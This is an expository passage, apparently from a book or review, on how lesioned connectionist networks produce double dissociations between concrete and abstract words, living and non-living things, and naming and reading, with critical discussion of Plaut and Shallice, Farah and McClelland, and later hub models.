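Plaut and Shallice damaged each of the five sets of connections at nine levels of severity, removing from 5% to 70% of the connections in the set. They made 50 random lesions at each level in each set, or 2,250 in all. Each percentage below is an average over 1,000 attempts (20 words after each of 50 lesions).

| Connections cut | Share cut | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
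|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to hidden | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Hidden to meaning | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Meaning back to hidden | 70% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Meaning to clean-up | 25% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| Meaning to clean-up | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up to meaning | 30% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Clean-up to meaning | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Cutting 20% of the connections from letters to hidden units (first row) leaves the network reading about twice as many concrete words as abstract ones, while cutting 70% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units (fifth row) leaves it better at abstract words. The two lesions do about the same harm overall, since the network reads 39% of all words after the first and 36% after the second.

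In this crossover, the first damaged network does better than the second on concrete words (52.7% against 28.4%), and the second does better than the first on abstract words (42.7% against 25.4%). Two levels of damage to a single resource can't produce this pattern if losing more of the resource never raises a score. The argument doesn't require the networks to match in overall accuracy, but the match makes it easy to see that neither is just a more damaged version of the other. Another pair of lesions gives an even closer match. The network reads about 17% of all words after losing either 40% of its connections from letters to hidden units or 70% of those from clean-up to meaning units. It reads 23.0% of concrete words and 10.4% of abstract words after the first lesion, and 12.2% of concrete words and 21.6% of abstract words after the second.

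The averages also pass Dunn and Kirsner's stricter test. The two scores move in opposite directions from the first row of the table to the fifth, then both fall from the fifth row to the last. This pattern is a reversed association. An investigator could conclude from it that more than one process is at work, and would be right, since the direct pathway and the clean-up pathway do different things. But it would be wrong to add that one of them reads concrete words and the other reads abstract words.

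The advantage for abstract words appeared only after severe damage. Cutting less than half of the connections to or from the clean-up units made no reliable difference between concrete and abstract words. Damage to the direct pathway favoured concrete words at every severity, by 22 points on average across the lesions that left overall accuracy between 15% and 85%. Damage to the connections from meaning back to hidden units did not reliably favour either kind of word.

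This asymmetry fits the patients quite well, since dozens of people with deep dyslexia had been described by 1993 and only CAV read abstract words better than concrete ones. But the match is weak evidence, because nobody knows how often a stroke does the equivalent of removing 70% of one set of connections and leaving the others alone.

### Why concrete words need the clean-up units

A concrete word activates many meaning units, which together send strong input to the clean-up units. In a simplified example, each active feature adds 0.2 to the sum that reaches a clean-up unit with a bias of zero. A word with 18 features then brings the sum to 3.6 and the unit's activation to 0.97, while a word with 5 features brings them to only 1 and 0.73. The real weights are both positive and negative, so strong input can also push a unit close to 0. Either way, a concrete word drives the clean-up units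 much closer to 0 or 1 than a word with few features does, and they can do more to correct its meaning.

When a lesion weakens the direct pathway, the meaning units receive a poor approximation of every word's meaning. The clean-up units can often repair it for *rope* but help much less with *role*, so the network makes more mistakes on abstract words.

Slight or moderate damage to the clean-up pathway removes some of the correction that concrete words get and the little that abstract words get, and the two losses roughly balance. After severe damage, the network can no longer read most concrete words because they depended on that correction. It can still read many abstract words because the direct pathway can produce their meanings with almost no correction.

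Plaut and Shallice looked for evidence of this in the undamaged network. After it settled on the meaning of a concrete word, most clean-up units were close to 0 or 1. For abstract words, they tended to stay near 0.5. A unit that stays near 0.5 for every abstract word does little to distinguish one from another, so the result supports the explanation.

In a second check, Plaut and Shallice found that concrete words were better organised by meaning than abstract words throughout, including before the clean-up units had any influence. This counts against their idea that abstract words rely more on the direct pathway, since one might then expect that pathway to organise abstract words better.

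This doesn't refute their explanation, because the direct pathway can produce a good first approximation for a word that still needs correcting. Training reduces the error of the whole network, so the direct pathway never had to get concrete words exactly right by itself. But it does mean that the direct pathway can't be described as the part that is good at abstract words. The dissociation depends on how much damage to each pathway impairs each kind of word.

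They also tested the network without lesioning it. To imitate patients who neglect one side of a word, they presented each word with its letters fading from full strength on the left to half strength on the right, plus some noise. The network read 77% of concrete words and 47% of abstract words correctly. A poor signal along the direct pathway was therefore enough to put abstract words at a disadvantage, as the explanation predicts.

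### How well the model fits CAV

The network's deficits are smaller than the patients'. Its largest average advantage was 28 points for concrete words, compared with PW's 54, and 14 points for abstract words, compared with CAV's 19. Plaut and Shallice would expect such differences from a model so much smaller than a human reading system.

A more serious complaint is that a model which can favour either kind of word can explain any patient. Plaut and Shallice answer that each deficit comes with other symptoms. When the damaged network confused two paired words, it usually gave the kind of word it could still read well. After damage to the direct pathway, concrete responses to abstract words, such as "tart" for *tact*, made up 15.6% of all errors, and abstract responses to concrete words made up 3.9%. After damage to the clean-up pathway, the figures were 0% and 23.8%.

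CAV's errors also favored abstract words. When CAV misread a word as one that looks similar, the response was more abstract than the printed word 63% of the time. CAV also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures. This suggests that the damage was in the representation of meaning, where the model's clean-up units are, and not in the pathway from letters.

The model predicts errors of meaning, but CAV made virtually none. Plaut and Shallice suggest that CAV could still sound out letters to a small extent, having once read 20% of a set of nonsense syllables, and may have used this ability to reject responses that sounded wrong. They admit that this suggestion is ad hoc until someone finds a similar patient who does make errors of meaning. They call the match with CAV suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right because it rests on one unusual person.

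The result also depends on concrete words having more features than abstract words. Plaut and Shallice gave them nearly four times as many, and without some such difference nothing would make the clean-up units favour concrete words. Jones's work independently supports the assumption that concrete words have more features, but Plaut and Shallice chose the ratio.

The effect of concreteness was tested in fewer network designs than the mixture of visual and meaning errors, which had appeared in a whole range of them. Still, a second network with a different architecture showed a similar effect of concreteness, whereas the advantage for foods did not recur when the architecture changed. Both networks were small, so individual units may have had too much influence.

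If the model is even roughly right, PW and CAV are much weaker evidence for separate stores of meaning than they had seemed. They had looked like good evidence because nobody could describe another plausible way for both patients' deficits to arise. In the network, two ordinary types of random lesion produce opposite deficits on average. Unlike the lesions in Ganis and Chater's spiral network, they don't have to target particular connections.

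Plaut and Shallice assume that damage can affect the direct and clean-up pathways separately, so the pathways would need to be at least partly separate in the brain. But these pathways have different functions from the modules in the older account. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that standard reasoning in neuropsychology would treat the same pair of deficits as evidence of one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

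### Equal lesions with unequal effects

The scores in the table are averages over 50 lesions, but a patient has only one brain injury. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined how much the effects of individual lesions of equal severity varied in the same network. He concluded that this variation raises concerns about studies of single patients.

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) describes the pattern he found. Damage between the letters and the hidden units usually impaired abstract words more, and damage to the clean-up pathway usually impaired concrete words more. But random damage in either place could occasionally have the opposite effect.

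A rough calculation shows why this is not surprising. After 25% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units were cut, the network averaged about 71% correct on both kinds of word. If each of the 40 words independently had a 71% chance of being read correctly, about 11% of lesions would leave the network reading at least four more concrete words than abstract ones, a difference of at least 20 points. Another 11% would produce the reverse. Out of 50 lesions, five or six would favor concrete words by this margin, and five or six would favor abstract words.

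Some lesions will reverse even a clear average advantage. Cutting 20% of the connections from letters to hidden units puts concrete words 27 points ahead on average, but by the same calculation, abstract words would still come out ahead after about 2% of these lesions. The calculation assumes that words fail independently. In the actual network, words that share letters or features depend on some of the same weights, so the gap between concrete and abstract words may vary more or less from lesion to lesion than the calculation predicts.

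Two patients could therefore have equally severe damage in the same place and still show opposite deficits. Testing one patient more thoroughly can make a researcher more confident that the patient reads abstract words better, but only studying a group of similar patients can show whether others with the same injury would too.

The model allows two explanations of why CAV read abstract words better. CAV might have had a typical severe lesion of the clean-up pathway, or a very unusual lesion of the direct pathway. If the lesion was in the clean-up pathway, comparing CAV with PW shows that concrete words depend more on clean-up. If it was in the direct pathway, the comparison shows almost nothing about how reading is organised, because the same injury would usually have produced PW's pattern instead. The evidence from spoken words favours the clean-up explanation, but the reading scores alone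 could not have decided between the two.

The variation among lesions can also be used to explain away patients who don't fit the model. Three patients were known who made errors of meaning but no visual errors, which the model does not predict. Plaut and Shallice suggested, among other explanations, that these patients might come from the tail of the distribution, but conceded that this was not completely satisfactory. If a theory can attribute every patient who doesn't fit to an unusual lesion, it is hard to test with single patients, so it needs to predict how common such patients should be.

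According to Plaut's *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, researchers used to think of the mind's functional architecture as a set of discrete components, each with a specific function or type of representation, joined by pathways. On that view, researchers can infer the components fairly directly from patients' deficits. Plaut argued that the specialisation behind the double dissociation in his network is not so directly related to the network's structure. A diagram of the network shows letters, hidden units, meanings and clean-up units, but nothing that corresponds to concrete or abstract words. Bullinaria accepts the result and disagrees only about whether the two damaged places should be called modules.

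### A network with no hidden layer

Plaut and Shallice's network has several layers, which could divide the work between them to some extent. Malharin and colleagues wanted to know whether opposite deficits would also appear in a simpler design. Their network has 51 letter units, each connected directly to 113 meaning units, with no hidden layer or separate clean-up units. Every meaning unit also connects to every other, and these recurrent connections serve as the clean-up pathway. When the network receives a word, activity cycles through them ten times.

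They combined the word lists from the two earlier models, for a total of 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights for 40 passes through the words. They lesioned the networks as they were after 25 passes, when they performed about equally well on both kinds of word. They made ten copies of each network to get 100 simulated patients. They cut between 10% and 80% of the connections, in steps of 10%, either from letters to meaning or among the meaning units.

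Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete words. But at every severity, some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. The ten original networks did not differ noticeably in this respect, so the exceptions came from the random choice of which connections to damage, not from a peculiarity of one network's training.

Damage to the connections among the meaning units had a more uniform effect. Apart from a few borderline cases after mild damage, it always harmed concrete words more. In Plaut's network, clean-up damage had occasionally harmed abstract words more, but that did not happen in this one. Malharin and colleagues also saw less variation among the simulated patients after this kind of damage. That may be partly because the network has about 12,700 of these connections, compared with about 5,800 from letters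 to meaning, so random differences in which ones are cut tend to average out.

Malharin and colleagues conclude that the recurrent connections become specialised for concrete words, which they describe as a division of labour and a partial modularity. Their tentative explanation, which differs slightly from Plaut and Shallice's, is that concrete words share many features, so the network needs its recurrent connections to keep their meanings apart. On this account, abstract words depend less on those connections because they have fewer features and overlap less.

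This puts them at odds with a theory by the psychologist Lorraine Tyler and colleagues, originally about living and non-living things. According to it, features that tend to occur together support one another and survive damage better. But in the flat network, cutting the recurrent connections impaired performance on the words whose features overlap most.

Their way of measuring performance makes this harder to interpret. They did not score words as right or wrong. They recorded the distance between the network's output and the correct meaning:

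distance = √Σ(target − output)²

This distance tends to be larger for words with more features. If damage lowers every active feature from 1 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.2 × √18 = 0.85 for a concrete word with 18 features, but only 0.2 × √5 = 0.45 for an abstract word with 5. The concrete word appears almost twice as damaged, although both have lost the same share of their activity. This could explain some of the deficit for concrete words after recurrent damage. It can't explain why damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, because the measure makes damage to abstract words look smaller.

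Another complication is that three-quarters of the training words were concrete, so concrete words as a group had more influence on the weights. Plaut and Shallice's model had 20 concrete and 20 abstract words and was scored on its spoken responses, so neither problem applies to it.

Malharin and colleagues set no minimum size for the difference. They counted a double dissociation whenever the same type of damage left some simulated patients worse on concrete words and others worse on abstract words. They argue that one case of each is enough by the usual logic, and that neuropsychologists routinely draw conclusions from patients who are impaired on both tasks but more so on one.

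Neuropsychologists draw such conclusions, but usually from large differences. Malharin and colleagues describe the relevant patients as strongly impaired in one function and weakly impaired in the other. Their simulated patients were fairly similar to one another, and they remark that none deviated greatly from the rest. A simulated patient whose two scores differ only slightly in the unexpected direction does not show a single dissociation in the sense of being much worse at one task. Many of these cases would presumably also fail Crawford's rule that the two scores must differ significantly.

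Such a lenient criterion is also very easy to meet with 100 simulated patients. If only 3% of lesions favour the less common direction, the chance that at least one patient in 100 will show it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is the two-tails problem that Juola and Plunkett warned of, and it is a reason to distrust small differences in real patients too.

The average effects are better evidence than the exceptions. In both the flat network and Plaut and Shallice's, damage between letters and meaning tends to harm abstract words more, while damage within meaning tends to harm concrete words more. The greater harm to concrete words in the flat network needs checking with a measure that does not depend on the number of features. In Plaut and Shallice's network, both effects were measured by counting correctly pronounced words, and the differences were 27 and 14 points in the two lesions compared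 above.

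## Opposite deficits in models of word meaning

The advantage for food words in Hinton and Shallice's lesioned network was an accident of one training run. But brain damage can also impair knowledge of a whole category, and the same pattern recurs across patients. In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, Warrington and Shallice (1984) described four people who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both their temporal lobes. All four were much better at identifying objects than living things and foods. Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy found the opposite deficit in two people after large strokes on the left side of the brain.

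| Patient | Test | Living things | Non-living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBR | Identifying pictures | 6% | 90% |
| SBY | Identifying pictures | 0% | 75% |
| VER | Matching spoken words to pictures | 86% (animals), 96% (flowers) | 63% |
| YOT | Matching spoken words to pictures | 86% (animals), 86% (flowers) | 67% |

JBR could define a compass as "tools for telling direction you are going" but could not define *parrot*. SBY defined a wasp as a "bird that flies".

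Warrington and her colleagues proposed that JBR might have lost visual knowledge, and YOT functional knowledge. People tell a leopard from similar animals mostly by how it looks, but they tell a desk from other furniture mostly by what it is for. The simplest explanation is that the brain stores knowledge of living things in one place and knowledge of other things in another, but Warrington's proposal would explain some exceptions to that division. The patients who had lost knowledge of living things also did badly with gemstones and fabrics, and one of the stroke patients still knew about very large outdoor objects such as bridges and windmills.

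However, JBR could not say that parrots talk or that people keep them as pets, which someone who had lost only visual knowledge should still know. Another patient with the same kind of deficit identified only 58% of animals from non-visual clues such as "king of the jungle". These failures seemed to favour a separate store of knowledge about living things.

### A network divided by kind of information

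Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, showed that a network with no such store can reproduce both deficits, including the loss of functional knowledge. They first checked Warrington's assumption by giving 42 students dictionary definitions of living and non-living things. They asked half the students to underline every description of a thing's appearance, and the other half every description of what it does or is for. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things (2.68 against 0.35 per thing) and by 1.4 to 1 for non-living things (1.57 against 1.11).

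The network has 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meanings. Of the meaning units, 60 are visual and 20 functional, which roughly matches the overall ratio in the definitions. Connections run in both directions within and between these groups, except that name units and picture units connect only through the meaning units. Farah and McClelland trained the network on ten living and ten non-living things, each a random pattern of +1s and −1s. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and non-living things used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units.

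They then destroyed a random share of either the visual or the functional units, and tested whether the network could produce the right name for a picture and the right picture for a name. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Units destroyed | Living things correct | Non-living things correct |
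|---|---|---|
| 40% of visual | 86% | 91% |
| 60% of visual | 70% | 88% |
| 80% of visual | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual | 5% | 73% |
| 40% of functional | 100% | 93% |
| 60% of functional | 100% | 88% |
| 80% of functional | 100% | 87% |
| 99% of functional | 100% | 73% |

The feature counts account for most of this. A living thing has 88% of its meaning in the visual units and only 12% in the functional units, so losing all the visual units reduces the network to chance on living things, while losing the functional units does little harm. A non-living thing has 58% of its meaning in the visual units and 42% in the functional units, so the network still gets 73% right after losing either set.

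The table shows a crossover when the 99% functional lesion is compared with a milder visual lesion. The network that lost 60% of its visual units scored 88% on non-living things and 70% on living things, while the network that lost 99% of its functional units scored 73% and 100%. The two 99% lesions have the largest effects but do not form a crossover, because they leave the same score on non-living things. The 15-point difference between 88% and 73% is only about two standard errors, since Farah and McClelland made just five lesions at each severity. But the overall pattern recurred in four variants of the model, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

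The model has separate pools of units for visual and functional information, and each deficit requires damage to one pool that largely spares the other. But neither pool is reserved for living things or for artefacts (man-made objects).

### Why visual damage also harms functional knowledge

To find out how destroying visual units affected functional knowledge, Farah and McClelland compared the activity of the intact functional units with the correct pattern. They scaled the match so that the undamaged network scored 1. After they destroyed 99% of the visual units, the match was 0.81 for non-living things and 0.65 for living things.

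The functional units for a living thing do worse because each unit needs support from other units to reach its proper activation. A functional unit of a living thing normally gets support from about 16.1 visual units and 1.1 other functional units, so without the visual units it keeps only 6% of its supporting units (1.1 of 17.2). A functional unit of a non-living thing keeps 38% (5.7 of 15.1). These percentages count all supporting units equally and leave out the input from names and pictures, which presumably keeps the match for living things from falling much further.

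Functional knowledge of living things was still less impaired than visual knowledge, as in most of the patients. A diagram with one box for visual knowledge and another for functional knowledge would not predict that damage to the first box impairs the contents of the second, because that effect depends on how the units inside the boxes interact.

The same model also explains a stranger deficit, in a patient McCarthy and Warrington described in 1988. The patient could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from spoken names, and had little trouble with non-living things in either case. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might have separate stores for each combination of category and type of input. Farah and McClelland instead cut connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. With 80% of them cut, the network identified 30% of living things and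 66% of non-living things from names, and everything from pictures.

When Farah and McClelland cut all of these connections, the score for living things fell to 0%, but the score for non-living things rose to 80%. They think the last 20% of the connections had been sending misleading activity to the visual units. The rise is only about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, losing more of a resource can improve a score, which contradicts the assumption behind the proof that a single resource cannot produce a crossover.

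The model depends on the feature counts, which were based on a narrow definition of functional knowledge. The students would have had no reason to underline the fact that an animal lives in Africa, because it describes neither the animal's appearance nor what the animal does or is for. The ratio of 7.7 to 1 therefore probably exaggerates how much of people's knowledge of animals is visual. A smaller difference between the categories might still produce opposite deficits, but presumably weaker ones.

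### How the impaired category can change as damage spreads

Farah and McClelland's explanation suits focal injuries. Alzheimer's disease causes diffuse damage, yet it too can affect one category more than the other. Perry writes in *Testing a computational account of category-specific deficits* that people with mild symptoms sometimes have more difficulty naming artefacts than natural kinds, such as animals and plants, while people with more severe symptoms almost always have more difficulty with natural kinds. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) proposed that these are two stages of the same process.

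Devlin, Gonnerman, Andersen and Mark Seidenberg developed the idea in a network model in 1998. Their network has separate locations for different types of feature, but not for different categories. Localised damage can therefore affect one category more than another, much as in Farah and McClelland's model. Widespread damage can also have this effect, because the categories differ in how their features are related.

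Some features regularly occur together. Things with wings often have beaks and can often fly, and a network that learns about many such things forms strong connections among these features. If damage weakens one feature, the others can help to activate it. Features that distinguish a thing from similar things, such as a zebra's stripes or a saw's serrated edge, get much less of this help. Natural kinds have more correlated features than artefacts do, so knowledge of them survives mild damage better. When the damage is severe, the correlated features can no longer support one another, and the network loses its knowledge of many natural kinds at once.

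A simplified example shows how this can reverse the deficit. Suppose each animal has ten correlated features, and a patient can recognise it if at least five survive, because the surviving features can restore the rest. Suppose each tool has one distinguishing feature, and the patient can recognise the tool only if that feature survives. Damage destroys each feature independently with the same probability.

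| Features destroyed | Animals recognised | Tools recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 80% |
| 40% | 83% | 60% |
| 60% | 37% | 40% |
| 70% | 15% | 30% |
| 80% | 3% | 20% |

Tools are the more impaired category until somewhat more than half of the features are gone, and animals are more impaired after that. (Real animals also have distinguishing features, and Devlin and colleagues' network has no fixed threshold of five.)

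This is a resource artefact. A patient with 20% damage and one with 70% damage have opposite deficits, but the less damaged patient does better on both categories. Shallice's requirement of a crossover would correctly stop an investigator from inferring separate components here.

Progressive damage to a single resource explains Alzheimer's disease much better than it explains these two patients. JBR identified 90% of objects, while YOT matched only 67% of objects to their names, although matching a word to a picture is usually easier than identifying the picture unaided. If both patients had damage to the same resource, JBR must have had more of it left, and YOT should have done no better than JBR with animals. But YOT scored 86% on animals and JBR scored 6%. The tests were different, so this is not a strict crossover, but an easier test seems unlikely to account for a difference of 80 points.

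Devlin and colleagues' model also predicts, unlike the theory of separate stores, that a patient's deficit should change from artefacts to natural kinds as the disease advances. They found the model's predictions about the course of the decline consistent with the patient data available then. But the early deficit for artefacts is hard to interpret, because healthy people quite commonly name living things better than non-living things. *When is Category Specific in Alzheimer's Disease?* (2004) makes this point and calls for studies of patients across a wider range of severity, since a mildly affected patient who names living things better may always have done so. Perry also argues that the model should meet further requirements, such as working with a realistic number of items and generalising to new ones.

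### Two diseases in one hub

In the models described so far, the deficit depends on the location or amount of damage. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007) suggested in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* that the kind of damage could also matter.

They compared herpes simplex encephalitis with semantic dementia. Both diseases affect much the same area, the front part of both temporal lobes. Herpes simplex encephalitis accounts for nearly half of all reported patients with a selective deficit for living things. In semantic dementia, this area wastes away and people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean, but the disease rarely affects one category more than another. Of 30 patients tested with proper controls, only one was worse with living things.

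Lambon Ralph and colleagues chose seven patients with encephalitis and seven with dementia so that the two groups scored similarly at matching words to pictures (90% and 86%). On a short naming test, the encephalitis group named 72% of animals and 93% of artefacts, while the dementia group named 48% and 44%. This is not a double dissociation, because the dementia group showed no reliable difference between the categories. The difference between the groups still needs explaining, since the two diseases damage nearly the same place.

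The network of Lambon Ralph and colleagues has one group of units for what things look like and another for names and verbal descriptions. Information passes between the two only through a shared layer of hidden units, the hub, where every unit helps represent every concept. The researchers trained the network on 30 living and 30 man-made things, with six kinds in each set. Different kinds of animal, such as birds and dogs, shared many features, while different kinds of artefact, such as cars and boats, shared few. The animals therefore had fairly similar patterns of activity in the hub, while the artefacts' patterns differed more.

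They imitated semantic dementia by cutting a random share of the connections into, out of and within the hub, and encephalitis by adding random noise to the weights of these connections. They made 25 lesions at each severity and, for each patient, chose the severity at which the network's word–picture matching was closest to the patient's. Cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts equally, whereas adding noise impaired the naming of animals more than that of artefacts.

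Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe the first kind of damage as mainly dimming the activity in the hub and the second as distorting it. Let S be the total input that a unit receives from other units, excluding its bias. If a lesion cuts each connection with probability q, the average of S over many lesions falls to (1 − q)S. Noise with an average of zero leaves the average of S unchanged but makes individual values vary. Every unit in this network has a bias of −2, so a unit for which S is 4 has a net input of 2 and an activation of 0.88. If a lesion cuts half its connections, S will typically fall to about 2 and the activation to about 0.5. The network gives a name only if the unit for that name is above 0.5, so a name unit with this damage would often produce no response.

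Distortion makes the network confuse things with similar patterns, so it harms animals most. On this account, dimming causes about as many errors for animals as for artefacts, but for different reasons. Because animals have similar patterns, even a weak signal tends to bring the hub close to some animal, although it may be the wrong one. The patterns for artefacts are further apart, so a weak signal may not bring the hub close enough to any of them.

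Lambon Ralph and colleagues say openly that they picked noise because it seemed likely to produce the pattern seen in encephalitis. They therefore tested three further predictions on the patients:

- For the same level of comprehension, people with encephalitis should be able to name more things than people with semantic dementia.
- People with encephalitis should more often give the name of a similar thing, such as "dog" for a fox, and people with dementia should more often say nothing or give a general term such as "animal".
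- The difference between categories in encephalitis should shrink when patients must give specific names, such as *kingfisher* or *Rolls-Royce*, because makes of car are about as similar to one another as species of bird.

The results supported all three predictions, although the first was already visible in the data that had inspired the model. In the test of the third and most interesting prediction, the encephalitis group gave the specific name for 28% of animals and 34% of artefacts, which is not a significant difference. Lambon Ralph and colleagues conclude that these patients have trouble telling similar things apart rather than a category-specific impairment, and that the animals in ordinary tests happen to be more alike than the artefacts.

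Seven patients are too few to show that the difference between animals and artefacts disappeared. The 95% confidence interval calculated from their individual scores runs from a 7-point advantage for animals to a 19-point advantage for artefacts, and five of the seven still did better with artefacts. On a longer test with ordinary names, the same group had scored 22 points higher on artefacts. The difference probably shrank, as the model predicts, but some of it may have remained.

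### The same lesions with different items

Guest and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect of the two kinds of damage in the hub network. That effect had been surprising because earlier modellers had mostly found that the kind of damage made no important difference. Plaut and Shallice, for example, had found equivalent deficits whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise to weights.

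They used two sets of 48 items. One came with a public version of the network's software. They generated the other from a template that gives the probability that each kind of thing has each feature, taken from the 2004 paper that first described the hub network. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used a different set, but in all three sets the animals resembled one another more than the artefacts did. They trained 20 networks on each of their two sets and made ten lesions of each network at every severity. The table shows which category the damaged networks named better.

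| Kind of damage | Items from the software | Items from the 2004 template |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No reliable difference | Animals |
| Noise on weights | Artefacts | Artefacts, by less |
| Removing hub units | Artefacts, slightly | Animals, slightly |
| Scaling weights | Artefacts, slightly | Animals, slightly |

The replication succeeded with the first set, because cutting connections harmed both categories equally and noise harmed animals more. It failed with the second set, because cutting connections harmed artefacts more. This is the opposite of the deficit in encephalitis and resembles the deficit of VER and YOT. Guest and colleagues generated more sets from the same template, bringing the total to 20, and the results for cutting connections and for noise generally held. The results for removing units and scaling weights varied too much between sets to establish which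 category was harmed more.

The reversed deficit is reliable but small. Guest and colleagues measured the area between the curves for the two categories. If they expressed severity as a proportion of connections cut, that area corresponds to an average advantage for animals of about four percentage points. The gap would be larger at intermediate severities, because the average includes lesions so mild or so severe that performance on the two categories was almost equal. Even so, it seems unlikely to match VER's 23-point advantage for animals over objects.

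Guest and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the number of features per item. Animals had about 42 features in the first set but only 36 in the second, while artefacts had about 25 in both. When they gave the animals in the second set more features, the networks behaved like those trained on the first. Extra features protect an item when connections are cut, but similarity to other items makes it more vulnerable, and animals have more features and are more alike. A modeller who cuts connections can reproduce the even decline of semantic dementia only by choosing items for which these two effects cancel out.

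Similarity among the animals could not by itself explain the discrepancy, because the animals' patterns in the hub were closer together than the artefacts' by about the same amount in both sets of networks.

They also doubt that cutting connections reduces activity. The trained networks had nearly equal numbers of positive and negative weights, so cutting connections at random removes about as much inhibition as excitation. This objection seems too strong, because a unit that is strongly active despite a bias of −2 must be getting more excitation than inhibition, and random cuts will reduce the difference on average.

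Their result from scaling down every weight is harder to answer. Scaling dims activity without adding random distortion, and it favoured artefacts with one set of items and animals with the other. So even if cutting connections dims the hub, dimming doesn't consistently favour either category. Guest and colleagues note that Lambon Ralph's group later explained the difference between the diseases in another way, through damage to different pathways followed by selective relearning.

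Different kinds of damage do not always produce different deficits. Guest and colleagues also lesioned a network, designed by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, that produces the sequence of actions for making tea or coffee. They trained 12 copies and ran each one 500 times per task. Cutting connections, removing units, and adding noise to weights or activations all had the same effects. Mild damage caused errors mostly at the boundaries between subtasks, such as after adding sugar. The network tended to skip a whole subtask when making coffee and to add one that did not belong when making tea. Only scaling the weights had a different effect, causing omissions and no other errors.

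Guest and colleagues suggest that the kind of damage matters in the hub network because animals and artefacts differ in how many features they have and how many they share, which affects how well each category withstands each kind of damage. Such differences do not play the same part in the tea and coffee tasks. A modeller who finds that one lesion spares animals and another spares artefacts therefore needs to check whether the result holds with a different but equally realistic set of items. If it doesn't, the deficit reflects the items at least as much as the network's design.

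Differences in what people have learned might also explain patients like VER and YOT, since the same injury could impair knowledge of animals in one person and of artefacts in another. Guest and colleagues warn that this explanation would make the hub model very hard to refute without independent evidence of the patients' earlier experience. They add that patients who lose knowledge of artefacts usually have damage further back in the left temporal lobe, which suggests that location matters as well.

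### Differences that exist before the damage

Dilkina, McClelland and Plaut (2008) examined such differences between naming pictures and reading words aloud in *A single-system account of semantic and lexical deficits*. As people with semantic dementia lose the ability to name things, they usually get worse at reading irregular words such as *pint*. One report described 48 such patients. But Dilkina and colleagues knew of six who could still read well. Patient EM named only 34% of pictures but read 98% of words. Some neuropsychologists took such cases as evidence that the brain has separate systems for knowledge of things and knowledge of words.

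Dilkina and colleagues' network also has a hub, which connects units for a word's spelling, its sound, what the object looks like and how people handle it. A smaller pathway links spelling directly to sound. This pathway can learn regular pronunciations fairly easily but needs help from the hub with irregular words, especially rare ones. The lesions removed units in the hub and connections to and from it but left the direct pathway intact.

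They varied three things to represent differences between people. The network had twice as much training on written words as on pictures, equal amounts, or half as much. The direct pathway had 10, 20 or 30 units. The lesion affected all the hub's connections equally, mainly those to the appearance units, or mainly those to the spelling units.

With equal training, a pathway of 20 units and an even lesion, the network matched two of the five patients. Varying these three factors allowed it to match all five, including EM. Doubling the amount of reading relative to pictures was enough to match EM, although changing other factors as well gave a better match. EM had been a secretary. Another of the five, PC, whose reading was impaired, had sold air conditioning and had not finished high school. EM had plausibly read more than PC, but nobody had measured either person's reading before the illness.

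These matches show that one hub could produce EM's scores, but they are weaker evidence that it did, because each patient had only six scores to match and there were 630 simulated conditions (63 combinations of the three factors, each at ten severities of damage). Dilkina and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out two systems. They had also not yet simulated EM's 97% accuracy at telling real words from invented ones.

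The term "single system" can also mislead, because reading has a route that avoids the damaged hub and naming does not, which helps explain why reading can survive when naming fails. Which task suffers also depends on the location of the lesion. When Dilkina and colleagues damaged only the connections between the hub and the appearance units, naming became much worse and reading hardly changed. Damage to the connections between the hub and the spelling units substantially impaired reading and had very little effect on naming. These opposite deficits reflect separate pathways into a shared hub, rather than separate stores of knowledge about things and words.

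The effect of reading experience does not depend on where the lesion is. When evenly spread lesions had reduced naming to 50%, networks with the most reading practice scored 18 points higher on irregular words than those with the least. If the lesion in the practised network were slightly more severe, its naming would fall below the other network's while its reading would still be better. The two networks' scores would then cross over, although the damage differed only in severity. This is possible because the networks were different before the damage, whereas the proof about single resources assumes they were the same. Both networks might still read better than they name, so they would not show opposite deficits.

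The later course of patients like EM fits this account fairly well. Patient WLP at first read 98% of a list of common words despite severe difficulty understanding words. Six months later the score on the same words was 85%, and four months after that it was 77%. If reading and naming depended on unrelated systems, there would be no particular reason for good readers to lose their reading later. But supporters of two systems can answer that the two could be neighbours in the brain and the disease could spread from one to the other.

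Dilkina and colleagues' model predicts that reading experience explains much of the difference between patients early in the disease, and that the location of the damage matters more later. Testing this would require brain scans and records of education, occupation and reading habits for a large group of patients.

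## Opposite deficits in models of word inflection, and the part played by chance

In the models of reading and word meaning, opposite deficits arise from a systematic difference between two kinds of item, such as how many features they have. Psychologists who study how people form past tenses have offered similar explanations. Some have also argued that opposite deficits can arise by chance, depending on which connections a lesion damages.

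### Why *walked* and *took* became a test case

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding *-ed*, as in *walked*. The rest, including many of the most common verbs, are irregular. Some don't change (*hit*), some change their vowel (*sang*), and a few are idiosyncratic (*went*). People readily add *-ed* to verbs they have never heard before, which suggests that they know a rule. They seem to have memorised *took*, since no general rule produces it.

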